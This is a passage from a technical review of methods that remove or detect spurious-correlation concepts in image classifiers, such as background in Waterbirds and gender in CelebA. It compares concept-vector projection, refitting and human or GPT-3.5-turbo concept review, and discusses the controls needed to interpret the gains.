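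The CelebA results don't apply directly to the released dataset. Half the people in these versions are blond, so the correlation between hair color and gender is 0.8 in the 90% version. In the released training set it is 0.31 (ignoring the sign), which is between the 60% version (0.2) and the 70% version (0.4). In the 60% version, INLP, RLACE, LEACE, JSE and no removal all have worst-group accuracies between 80.0% and 81.9%. This suggests that the choice of method matters much less on the released dataset, though the comparison is rough because the gender skew in that dataset is almost entirely among blonds.

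Waterbirds has the opposite problem, because its released version has a stronger correlation than most of the versions tested. In a 95% version, JSE's worst-group accuracy fell to 83.3%, and water backgrounds again raised the share of "waterbird" answers, this time by 6.3 points. Holstege and colleagues suspect that this version has too few minority images to separate the two directions reliably.

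### Removing background concepts from CLIP

CLIP is a network trained on images and their captions. It gives each image and each text an embedding, a list of numbers in a shared space, and can classify a picture by finding the class description with the closest embedding. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* breaks image embeddings down into concepts without using concept labels:

1. Normalise the embeddings and find the perpendicular directions along which they vary most.
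2. Rotate these directions together until each image has large values on a few of them and values near zero on the rest (a procedure called Varimax).
3. Name each direction after the text descriptions that score highest on it.

An image's embedding is then approximately a weighted sum of the concept directions, and the weights are called loadings. Because the directions are perpendicular, setting a loading to zero is the same as projecting out its direction. An earlier method, SpLiCE, describes each embedding with a few words from a fixed list. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* argues that a fixed list loses information if it doesn't match the concepts in the embeddings.

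According to the paper's abstract, removing background concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a popular dataset with a spurious correlation. The abstract doesn't give the starting accuracy or specify whether the increase is in percentage points.

The method uses no background labels, so it avoids the error of averaging over water pictures that mostly show waterbirds. The correlation between bird type and background can still enter through the images. The paper proves that Varimax recovers the true concepts, up to their order and signs, if the loadings are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values, and is 3 for a normal distribution.

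The Waterbirds training images would not meet these conditions if bird type and background were yes/no loadings. Bird type and background have a correlation of 0.87, so they aren't independent. A yes/no variable has a kurtosis above 3 only if its rarer value occurs in fewer than about 21% of cases, but 23% of the training images show waterbirds and 26% show water. Narrower concepts, such as a single kind of gull, could meet the kurtosis condition but would still be correlated with the background. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a decomposition fitted to these images would give a "forest" direction free of landbirds. Fitting the decomposition to a broader collection of images might work better.

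The paper also tests whether embeddings contain any structure at all. It randomly and independently rotates each image's embedding, then checks whether the originals have more pronounced directions than the rotated copies. Photographs from ImageNet passed clearly, but random noise did not (p-values between 0.55 and 0.81). A stable blend of forest and landbird would also pass, because it is a form of structure.

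### Concept vectors compared with other remedies

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five corrections using very little data. They tested CelebA but not Waterbirds. Their two CelebA tasks were hair colour, with gender as the correlate, and smiling, with an added watermark as the correlate. The other datasets were synthetic squares on a bright or dark background, tissue slides from two hospitals, and images of ovarian follicles whose size correlates with their stage of growth. Except for the follicles, each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only 8 training and 2 validation images in the smallest groups. All networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch.

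P-ClArC projects out a concept vector and can then fine-tune the later layers, while RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with the same kind of penalty as Pahde and colleagues. Both methods learn the vector from images of a single class. On the hair-colour task, they compare men and women with the same hair label, so the vector is less likely to pick up hair colour.

The other three are:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, refits the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
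- Group DRO is here applied to an already trained network.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the true class changed as well. If it didn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

The next table shows the results for hair colour, in per cent, when the methods had the true group labels. In the symmetric version, gender is split 98 to 2 in one class and 2 to 98 in the other. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and the other 98 to 2.

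| Method | Average over groups, symmetric | Worst group, symmetric | Average over groups, asymmetric | Worst group, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 72.7 | 38.2 | 76.2 | 40.6 |
| DFR | 73.1 | 35.8 | 76.9 | 41.8 |
| Group DRO | 73.0 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 43.0 |
| P-ClArC | 74.4 | 38.8 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5 | 55.8 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| CFKD | 79.1 | 52.1 | 87.2 | 67.9 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions, and RR-ClArC came second overall. P-ClArC was never the best, but it was the only one of these three explanation-based methods that improved the average on all nine.

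The set-up partly explains this ranking. CFKD needs no group labels, but its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. DFR had only 32 images for refitting in most datasets. On the follicles it had 372, and it raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD. Its poor results on CelebA are therefore weak evidence of how last-layer refitting performs with a reasonable amount of data. The smallest group in the hair-colour test set has 165 images, so P-ClArC's rise from 38.2% to 38.8% in the symmetric version amounts to one more correct image.

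A more basic limitation of the study as a test of concept vectors is that Delzer and Bender chose the layer, the type of vector and the length of fine-tuning by average group accuracy on the validation set. When a group has two validation images, a different prediction for one of them changes that average by 12.5 points. They also selected the final vector because it helped, so its success is not independent evidence of alignment.

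Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison without true group labels. They used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps of the network's decisions so that a researcher can label whole clusters at once. SpRAy produced no usable labels for either hair-colour version. On the follicles, its labels lowered RR-ClArC's average from 79.8% to 68.8%, worse than no correction, but raised P-ClArC's from 76.6% to 78.3%. They take gains like P-ClArC's as a sign that choosing models on so few validation images is unreliable.

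### Why accuracy can rise without an aligned vector

The additive model shows how inaccurate a background vector can be before deleting it stops helping. With the released Waterbirds group sizes and a noise variance of 0.1, a least-squares bird classifier is right on about 70% of its worst group before any deletion. The table shows the results of deleting a background vector tilted towards the bird direction and refitting the classifier.

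| Cosine of the deleted vector with the true background direction | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 94% |
| 0.97 | 87% |
| 0.90 | 77% |
| 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.77 (mean difference) | 58% |

Deleting any vector whose cosine with the true background direction is above about 0.85 improves worst-group accuracy. At 0.90, the vector is 26 degrees from the true direction and its bird component is almost half as large as its background component, yet deleting it still raises worst-group accuracy by 7 points. The size of the rise is more informative than whether there is one, but researchers can't interpret it without knowing how much a perfect deletion would raise accuracy.

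Refitting is another possible cause. DFR assumes that a network trained on skewed data still learns features of the bird, but that its last layer gives the background too much weight. Refitting that layer on balanced data can then correct the classifier without any concept vector. According to Delzer and Bender, Kirichenko and colleagues matched the performance of methods such as group DRO by refitting on a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data.

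Holstege and colleagues partly control for this. Their classifier without removal is also a last layer fitted to the same skewed activations, so JSE's gain over it must come from more than refitting. But they also fitted a last layer with equal weight on all groups and deleted nothing:

| Worst-group accuracy | JSE | Group-weighted refitting, no removal |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 90% | 87.8 | 87.6 |
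| Waterbirds, 95% | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| CelebA, 90% | 74.4 | 77.9 |
| CelebA, 95% | 71.1 | 76.2 |

Worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the activations lack a background signal or the last layer ignores it. Whitening, which doesn't delete anything either, also raised the accuracy of Waterbirds probes. JSE has a practical advantage when few images have background labels, because it can learn the directions from those images and then fit the bird classifier on the whole training set. With 500 or 1,000 labelled images, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was slightly higher on average than that of group-weighted refitting.

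Holstege and colleagues also tested whether the benefit is specific to the deleted concept. In the 80% version of CelebA, blond hair was correlated with gender and with not wearing glasses. They used JSE to delete gender, glasses or both, and computed worst-group accuracy separately for gender and for glasses.

| Deleted | Worst group by hair and gender | Worst group by hair and glasses |
|---|---|---|
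| Nothing | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Glasses | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| Gender | 80.0 | 71.8 |
| Both | 78.7 | 69.0 |

Deleting glasses barely changed the gender result, which suggests that deleting an arbitrary direction would not produce the gain that deleting gender did. Deleting gender had a less specific effect, since it also raised the glasses result by 8 points, compared with 10 points for deleting glasses. If men in these photographs wear glasses more often, the gender directions may include glasses, or a classifier that relies less on gender may make fewer mistakes on people who wear them. Only 30 blond people in the test set wear glasses, so the exact figures are uncertain. Someone who deleted "gender" by mistake and looked only at the last column could still believe that they had found the glasses direction.

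Tuning can also produce a gain. If researchers use the balanced Waterbirds validation set to choose the layer or the number of directions to delete, they may pick a setting that helps the minority groups whether or not it removes background information. Holstege and colleagues avoided this by tuning on validation data with the same correlation as the training data, but their weighted loss may have given the rare groups extra influence.

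### Controls that separate the explanations

| Possible explanation for the gain | Control | Expected result for an aligned vector |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Refit in the same way without deleting anything | Little or no gain |
| Deletion of any kind | Delete the same number of random directions, or an unrelated concept | Little or no gain |
| A mixed vector | Measure the background effect by group, and bird-probe accuracy on balanced data | No background effect, bird probe as accurate as before |
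| Tuning on balanced data | Fix the settings in advance, or tune on skewed data | The gain remains |

Deleting a random direction is an easy control to beat. In 300 dimensions, a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/300 with the true background direction, so deleting it hardly affects the background signal. Comparison with this control can reveal gains that come from the rest of the procedure, but not whether the concept vector mixes the background with other features.

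False background labels would provide a stricter control. A researcher could give each image a made-up label that matches its bird type as often as the real background does but is otherwise random. A vector learned from these labels would encode bird type but not background. If deleting it changed the group accuracies in the same way as deleting the real background vector, the likely cause of both changes would be the removal of bird-type information.

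Another useful check is whether the deleted concept is really gone. The adversarial result above shows that this check needs a newly trained probe, and the reversed shortcuts show that it needs balanced data. Holstege and colleagues ran a version of it on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They tried to reconstruct both features from the altered activations, using test data in which the two were uncorrelated. JSE preserved the main-task feature, while the other methods removed part of it. LEACE had prevented linear classifiers from predicting the unwanted label, but information about the unwanted feature remained.

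Holstege and colleagues also repeated Kumar and colleagues' test on a network that never used the unwanted concept, so any loss of accuracy is damage to the main task. The network was a language model that judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted concept was exclamation marks. Only JSE caused no loss, and the other methods did more damage as the correlation increased. The same test would be easy to run on Waterbirds by training the network on the 50% version, learning the background vector from the 90% version, and deleting that vector.

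## Detection experiments: can concept methods and their users find the shortcut?

Every removal experiment starts from labels for the background or for gender, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut. A person who inspects an unfamiliar network may have no such labels and no idea what it relies on. Concept methods could help that person confirm a suspected shortcut, for example by computing a TCAV score from pictures of water. They could also help find a shortcut that nobody has named, which is much harder. TCAV can't find such a shortcut alone, because it tests only the concepts for which the user supplies pictures.

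### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both tasks. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age classes, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, so that a network could recognise the class by the signal alone.

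They then checked that the networks used the signal by adding it to images that a network did not assign to the marked class and measuring the share it now assigned to that class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This test requires a stronger reliance on the shortcut than is usual in Waterbirds. The standard network of Sagawa and colleagues classified 60% of its worst group correctly, so changing the background would change its answer less often, and it would probably fall between the two cut-offs.

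Adebayo and colleagues compared three types of explanation: heatmaps of important pixels, TCAV scores, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They measured three things:

- Known signal: whether the explanation points to the signal when the network uses it and the image contains it.
- Unknown signal: whether explanations for images without the signal differ between the shortcut network and the normal one.
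- False alarms: whether a normal network's explanation also points to the signal when the image contains it.

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the anatomical concepts for TCAV, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. When the researchers also supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the network's reliance on that shortcut. It did not detect reliance on the blur, even when they tested for blur directly. With only the anatomical concepts, the scores of the shortcut network and the normal network did not differ significantly.

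A non-significant test doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but there is a reason to expect little difference. A TCAV score doesn't depend on how much a step toward the concept raises the output, so a network that learned to use the tag and gave the wrist half its former weight would keep the same score for "wrist".

Unlike TCAV, the heatmaps raised false alarms. On the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the network that ignored it, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the network used it.

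They also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts, so the user doesn't have to supply any. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using explanations. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

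| Participants saw | Normal network, not told | Shortcut network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people who had not been told about the signals, and that only TCAV worked for people who had. With TCAV, however, participants' median rating of the shortcut network was one point below their median rating of the normal network whether or not they had been told. The warning lowered both medians by a point, so the warning may have made participants more suspicious in general without helping them tell the networks apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but the result shows how a study that includes no normal network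 can mistake general suspicion for detection.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score that researchers can compare across all types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had used image similarity for heatmaps and significance tests for TCAV, so their results for the two are not on a common scale.

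### Supplying a list of suspects

A researcher who doesn't know the shortcut can test a long list of candidates. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this in 2023 with DISC ("Discover and Cure"). DISC searches a concept bank, a collection of named concepts with images generated from text, for concepts whose link to the label is unstable across parts of the training data. It then mixes images of those concepts into the training images to weaken the link.

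*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reuses this bank and prints its contents. The bank has more than 200 entries, mostly colours, textures, scenes, household objects and body parts. They include "bamboo", "forest", "sea" and "lake", which match the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and "male-face" and "female-face", which would cover the CelebA shortcut.

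A bank of this kind reduces the search for an unknown shortcut to testing a few hundred listed candidates. That is useful when the list is broad, but success on Waterbirds is weak evidence that the method would find shortcuts nobody thought to include. The bank can also lack the concepts needed for the task itself. Enouen and Galhotra point to earlier work in which none of the bank's concepts distinguished waterbirds from landbirds well, so a classifier limited to the bank would have had to rely mostly on the background. They therefore added descriptions of bird features from CUB.

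### Finding concepts from the network's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* needs neither a list of concepts nor labels for the correlated property. It uses only class labels on a set of held-out images, called the audit set. For the class "waterbird", it works like this:

1. Collect the audit images that the network classifies as waterbirds, cut them into patches, and record the activations of each patch.
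2. Break these activations down into ten concept vectors without negative entries. Each activation is then approximately a sum of non-negative amounts of these vectors, and a concept is active if its amount is above zero.
3. Take the images that the network gets wrong, and move their activations one step in the direction that most quickly corrects the answer.
4. Record which concepts the step switches on or off.

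In a missed waterbird, the bird's own features should already be active, so the step can't switch them on. If the bird stands in a forest, however, the missing evidence is water, and the step should switch "water" on. In a landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird, water is likely to be active already, and the step should switch it off. The bias score of a concept is

$$S=\tfrac12\,(E_{\text{FN}}+E_{\text{FP}})$$

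where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of missed waterbirds in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of false waterbirds in which the step switches the concept off, minus the share in which it switches it on. If the net shares are 70% and 50%, the score is 0.6.

The method flags concepts that score above 0.55. Each term is at most 1, so a concept has to respond to both kinds of mistake to be flagged. This gives some protection against wrongly flagging a concept such as "gull", a likely error with a class as varied as waterbirds. The gull concept is inactive in a picture of a mallard, so the step might activate it in a misclassified mallard, but that alone could not raise its score above 0.5.

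The study ran the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour, and checked the results against the known shortcuts. On Waterbirds, it measured how much of a concept's most strongly activating patches lay outside the bird's outline. For each class, the method reliably produced a concept dominated by background, and concepts with scores above 0.55 had patches that averaged more than 80% background.

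These percentages need a baseline, because most of a typical Waterbirds picture is background. If birds covered 20% of the average picture, random patches would be 80% background too. The content of the patches is more convincing evidence. An open-vocabulary image classifier labelled the main landbird concept "bamboo" and the main waterbird concept "wave" and "sea". These labels match the scenes that Sagawa and colleagues used.

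A further check compared each concept's activity on test images with the labels for the shortcut property. The next table gives the average number of flagged concepts and their average absolute correlation with the shortcut, counting only statistically significant correlations.

| Network trained on | Audit set | Concepts flagged | Correlation, flagged concepts | Correlation, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
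| Colored MNIST, colour tied to digit | Same colours as in training | 4.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Colored MNIST, colour tied to digit | Colours at random | 5.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Colored MNIST, colour tied to digit | Different colours | 2.7 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Colored MNIST, colours at random | Colour tied to digit | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Colored MNIST, colours at random | Colours at random | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
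| Waterbirds | Described as same correlation | 4.3 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | Described as same correlation | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the method found the background, because a concept that detected only the bird would have zero correlation with the background on the balanced test set.

CelebA's test set keeps the skew between hair colour and gender, so a concept can correlate with gender just by detecting hair colour, which the network is supposed to use. Based on the group counts, a perfect detector of blond hair would have a correlation of 0.26 with gender. The flagged concepts averaged 0.16, so hair colour could explain their whole correlation. One flagged "blond" concept was labelled "human hair", "hair" and similar terms, and the study suggests that it captures the shape or length of the hair. A user who didn't already suspect hair length could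 easily mistake this concept for a legitimate one.

### Why the controls exist only for Colored MNIST

Experimenters can recolour any digit in Colored MNIST, so they can easily produce audit sets with random colours or a different colour for each digit. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* treats Waterbirds and CelebA as available only with the correlation found in the training data.

Researchers can avoid this limit in Waterbirds, because the released validation set is already balanced and the published scripts can produce other proportions. If the audit set was the released validation set, it was less skewed than described and contained more of the mistakes that the method depends on. Gender in a CelebA photo is harder to change than colour in an image of a digit, but researchers can choose a balanced subset, as Holstege and colleagues did.

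The more important control is a network that never learned the shortcut, and the study includes one only for Colored MNIST. The method still flagged an average of between one and two concepts in that network, though their correlation with colour was close to zero. None scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have removed these false alarms. The method also missed some real shortcuts. Grey was tied to the digit nine, but no run flagged a concept for it. Running the same control on Waterbirds would require a network trained on the uncorrelated version that Holstege and colleagues built.

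Removing flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. On Colored MNIST, the flagged concepts clearly tracked the colour shortcut, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set.

### Reviewers who mark concepts as spurious

Enouen and Galhotra let human reviewers decide which concepts are shortcuts in two kinds of concept bottleneck model. A PIP-Net model has 100 to 200 concepts, each a visual pattern that the reviewer sees as a set of image patches. A post-hoc model uses about 10 to 30 concepts, each a phrase such as "hooked seabird beak" or "lake", scored with CLIP.

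Six computer science graduate students reviewed the concepts of both models on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the correlate is an indoor or outdoor scene. GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, also reviewed the phrases, and its reviews covered CelebA and a set of skin images as well. Enouen and Galhotra then tried several ways of using the marks:

- Removal sets the weights of the marked concepts to zero.
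- Ordinary retraining removes them and then trains again on the same data.
- CBDebug, their own method, reweights and alters the training images before retraining.

To find the weights, CBDebug scores every training image on the marked concepts and pairs these scores with the image's label. It then shuffles the labels to break any link with the scores, and trains a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a pair the probability $\eta$ of being shuffled, the image gets the weight

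$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A waterbird in a forest looks like a shuffled pair, so it gets a large weight. CBDebug also blends or pastes pictures of the marked concepts into images with small weights. For example, it adds bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on a lake.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, marked by students | Post-hoc model, marked by students | Post-hoc model, marked by GPT-3.5-turbo |
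|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Removal | 74.4 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 33.2 | 38.0 |
| Reweighting only | 74.2 | 55.6 | 61.9 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 51.9 | 58.3 |

Removing concepts hurt the post-hoc model badly, probably because it had few others to use. After reviewers removed concepts such as "lake" and "forest", ordinary retraining let the shortcut return through "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug did much better, although its results for the post-hoc model varied widely between the students' sessions (standard deviation 16 points).

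On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% when GPT-3.5-turbo reviewed the concepts, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The original model had used "male face" as evidence for dark hair. After a single round of review, the model's top concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house", which have nothing to do with hair.

The weights also show how well the marked concepts substituted for real background labels. For one randomly chosen student, waterbirds on land got an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water 0.6. Exact background labels would have given 14.7 and 0.27. By the same calculation, the student's weights reduce the correlation between bird type and background from 0.87 to roughly 0.5, whereas exact labels would have reduced it to zero.

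### Concepts tied to image regions

Reviewers might find a shortcut more easily if they could see where each piece of evidence comes from. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* describes a concept bottleneck model built for this. CLIP chooses concepts that fit the image, a detector locates them, and a segmentation model cuts out the corresponding regions. The classifier scores each region separately and adds up the results:

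$$\ell_y=\sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,g_{i,y}$$

Here $g_{i,y}$ is the support that region $i$ gives to class $y$, $\alpha_{i,y}$ is the attention it receives, and $\ell_y$ is the output for the class. A user can see how much a patch of forest contributed to the answer "landbird". Each region enters the classifier separately, which avoids the problem with heatmaps from late layers, where information has already spread across the image.

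The model reached 72.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while the best of the other concept bottleneck models compared reached 65.1%. Its training loss used no group labels. Methods that use them, such as group DRO, can reach higher worst-group accuracy. These accuracies don't measure whether a person who read the model's explanations would notice the shortcut.

Some shortcuts could also be missing from the explanation. The detector can locate only concepts on the list, so a blurred background would probably never become a separate region. The preprocessing also discards regions that cover more than a set fraction of the image, so an ocean that fills most of the picture might be discarded. The classifier would then not use the ocean as a separate region, and the user would not see it listed.

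### Detection or prior knowledge?

The debugging results on Waterbirds have a circularity problem. Anyone who knows that the background is the shortcut will mark background concepts, whatever the network does, and will then score well on worst-group accuracy.

Enouen and Galhotra nearly revealed the answer in their instructions. They told the students about a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and asked them to mark PIP-Net concepts that did not focus on the correct object. For the post-hoc model, they said they had added some potentially spurious candidates. They told GPT-3.5-turbo that a spurious concept is one that is not a physical attribute of the object, and gave background scenery as an example.

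GPT-3.5-turbo's results suggest that a reviewer needs little evidence about the network. The model was given the name of a concept and a one-line description of the task, but no images or weights, yet its marks led to a worst-group accuracy of 58.3%, compared with 51.9% for the students' marks. The difference is well within the variation between sessions. A simple rule such as "mark all scenery" would probably have done about as well. The students agreed on 97.9% of the PIP-Net concepts for Waterbirds, as one would expect if they all applied such a rule.

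Enouen and Galhotra could reasonably reply that they designed the method for experts, whose knowledge is supposed to be part of it. An ornithologist knows that a lake is not part of a duck, even if she doesn't know how Waterbirds was made. She can then use the network's concept list to see which of the many possible irrelevant properties the network uses. The objection also doesn't affect the comparison between CBDebug and ordinary retraining, since both start from the same marks.

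This reply supports using the method to act on a suspicion, but it doesn't show that the method helps people find shortcuts they would not have suspected. A rule that rejects everything outside the object works on Waterbirds because the shortcut happens to lie outside the bird. The same rule would not catch a hair-colour classifier that relied on hair length, because length is an attribute of the hair itself.

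A study could separate detection from prior knowledge by combining Adebayo and colleagues' two groups with networks whose shortcuts differ. The Waterbirds scripts and the CUB annotations would make this practical:

1. Train some networks with the usual background shortcut, and others on data in which bird type and background are uncorrelated.
2. Train further networks with a shortcut inside the bird's outline. For example, mirror the cut-out birds so that most waterbirds face left and most landbirds face right, and leave random mirroring out of the training.
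3. Tell half of the reviewers which shortcuts are possible, and tell the other half nothing. Use neutral instructions without examples of backgrounds.
4. Give some reviewers the real explanations, and others explanations taken from a different network.
5. For each shortcut, compare how often reviewers report it in networks that use it with how often they report it in networks that don't.

If reviewers reported a background shortcut in 90% of the networks that had one and in 85% of those that did not, the explanations would have contributed at most 5 percentage points to the detection rate. With 100 judgements for each group of networks, the standard error of that difference would also be about 5 points, so a study of this size could detect only a fairly large benefit. The mirrored birds would be the hardest case for a concept bank, because a list of colours, textures and objects has no entry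 for "facing left".

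## Experiments with many correlated attributes

The usual CelebA test uses only hair colour and gender, but the dataset has labels for 38 other attributes, and a vector for one attribute can pick up any of the others. Suppose each attribute $j$ had its own perpendicular direction $u_j$ in the network, with all signals equally strong. The mean-difference vector for attribute $c$ would then be

$$v_c=\sum_{j}\big[P(j\mid c)-P(j\mid \text{not } c)\big]\,u_j$$

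The bracketed term is 1 for $c$ itself. For every other attribute, it is that attribute's frequency among people with $c$ minus its frequency among people without $c$. A "necktie" vector would therefore contain some "male", some "mustache", and a negative amount of "lipstick".

### Two blocks of attributes

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained two image networks, a VGG16 and a ResNet-18, to recognise blond hair. At the last convolutional layer, they computed a mean-difference vector for each of the 40 attributes.

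The cosines between these vectors form the same two blocks as the label correlations, one for attributes associated with women and one for those associated with men. Beards and mustaches often occur together, so their vectors point in similar directions, while the vectors for "mustache" and "makeup" point in opposing directions. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" also have similar vectors. As in the two-concept case, the labels alone can produce this pattern.

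The attributes are linked for different reasons. A goatee rules out the label "no beard" by definition. Smiling lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth. Neckties and mustaches go together only because both are more common among men. Any method that separates the vectors must treat all these links alike unless someone specifies which ones to keep.

### A penalty for overlapping vectors

Erogullari and colleagues adjust all the vectors together after the network has been trained. If the vectors have length 1 and form the rows of a matrix $C$, then $CC^\top$ contains the cosine of every pair. The penalty is

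$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}=\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of different vectors, so it is zero only when every pair is perpendicular. They add it to the loss that defines the original vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ pushes the vectors more strongly towards right angles. A second version gives selected pairs more or less weight, so a user could separate "necktie" from "mustache" and leave "goatee" and "no beard" mostly alone.

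The experiments use two measures of success, orthogonality and AUROC. A vector's orthogonality is 1 minus its average absolute cosine with the other vectors, so a value of 1 means it is perpendicular to all of them. The AUROC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.

Orthogonality alone is easy to achieve, because both networks have 512 channels at this layer and random directions in 512 dimensions would have an orthogonality score of about 0.96. The AUROC is therefore needed to check that a vector is still related to its concept.

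They also used FunnyBirds, the computer-generated birds from the probe experiments, with 50 classes and a planted correlation between beaks and tails. Each beak type came with a particular tail type in 70% of cases. If the four beak types were equally common, the correlation coefficients for these matched pairs would be about 0.53 for two of the beak types and 0.32 for the other two, which share a tail type.

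On both datasets and both networks, 300 rounds of adjustment made the vectors nearly or completely perpendicular. In most runs the average AUROC rose at first, then settled slightly below its starting value. The change varied by attribute. In the VGG16 on CelebA, AUROC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young", and barely changed for "black hair". Both blocks included some attributes that gained and others that lost.

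In a separate test on CelebA, Erogullari and colleagues started from random vectors and varied the weight of the orthogonality penalty, $\alpha$, from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Values between $10^{-4}$ and 1 gave high orthogonality and an AUROC slightly above that of vectors trained without the penalty. At much larger values, the vectors stayed orthogonal but the AUROC dropped sharply.

A mixed vector can outscore the true direction on skewed data, as the Waterbirds calculation showed for accuracy, so a small loss of AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that a vector has become worse. "Young" may have lost accuracy because its vector no longer reflects grey hair or make-up, or because the penalty moved it away from youth. Computing AUROC on balanced images would help distinguish these explanations.

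### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Erogullari and colleagues tested whether the adjusted vectors are more useful in two applications. In the first, they encoded CelebA portraits with an image generator, moved the encodings along the "necktie" vector, and decoded them back into pictures. The original vector added neckties, but also mustaches and eyeglasses. The adjusted vector added neckties with fewer of these side effects. They show example images but don't report how often each attribute appeared.

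In the second application, they planted two artefacts and tested removing one. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, so that a VGG16 would learn it as a shortcut for "blond". They also added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and to 10% of those without one. They then deleted the timestamp vector using P-ClArC, the projection method that Delzer and Bender also tested.

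Deleting the original vector helped slightly on test images with timestamps but considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. Deleting the adjusted vector worked well on both. More of the adjusted vector's heatmap also fell on the timestamp itself, whereas the original vector's heatmap included the box.

The box probably explains little of the damage on clean images, since it has no direct connection with hair colour. The timestamp's link with blond hair is a more likely cause. With the proportions of CelebA's training set, about 93% of images with a timestamp show blond people, against 10% of those without. The original timestamp vector would therefore contain 0.84 of the "blond" direction, the same amount as the Waterbirds background vector contains of the "bird" direction. Deleting the timestamp vector removes information that the classifier needs.

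The penalty separated the timestamp vector from other vectors, including the one for "blond hair", so the adjusted vector benefited from labels for the main task, as the joint method of Holstege and colleagues did. The experiment lacks a simpler comparison with a mean-difference vector learned from blond images alone, which would contain no difference in blondness. That vector would still contain some of the box, but deleting that should do little harm to a hair-colour classifier.

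### Is a right angle the right target?

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that perpendicular vectors are useful in practice because a step along one leaves the scores on the others unchanged. Its example of the problem they avoid is word representations in which changing the gender also changes the profession.

The additive model also supports the penalty if the true directions are perpendicular. If the penalty turned two vectors away from each other by equal amounts until they formed a right angle, the background vector's error on Waterbirds would fall from 40 degrees to 1, and the bird vector's from 42 degrees to 1. On CelebA, the "male" vector's error would fall from 13 degrees to 5, and the "blond" vector's from 23 degrees to 5.

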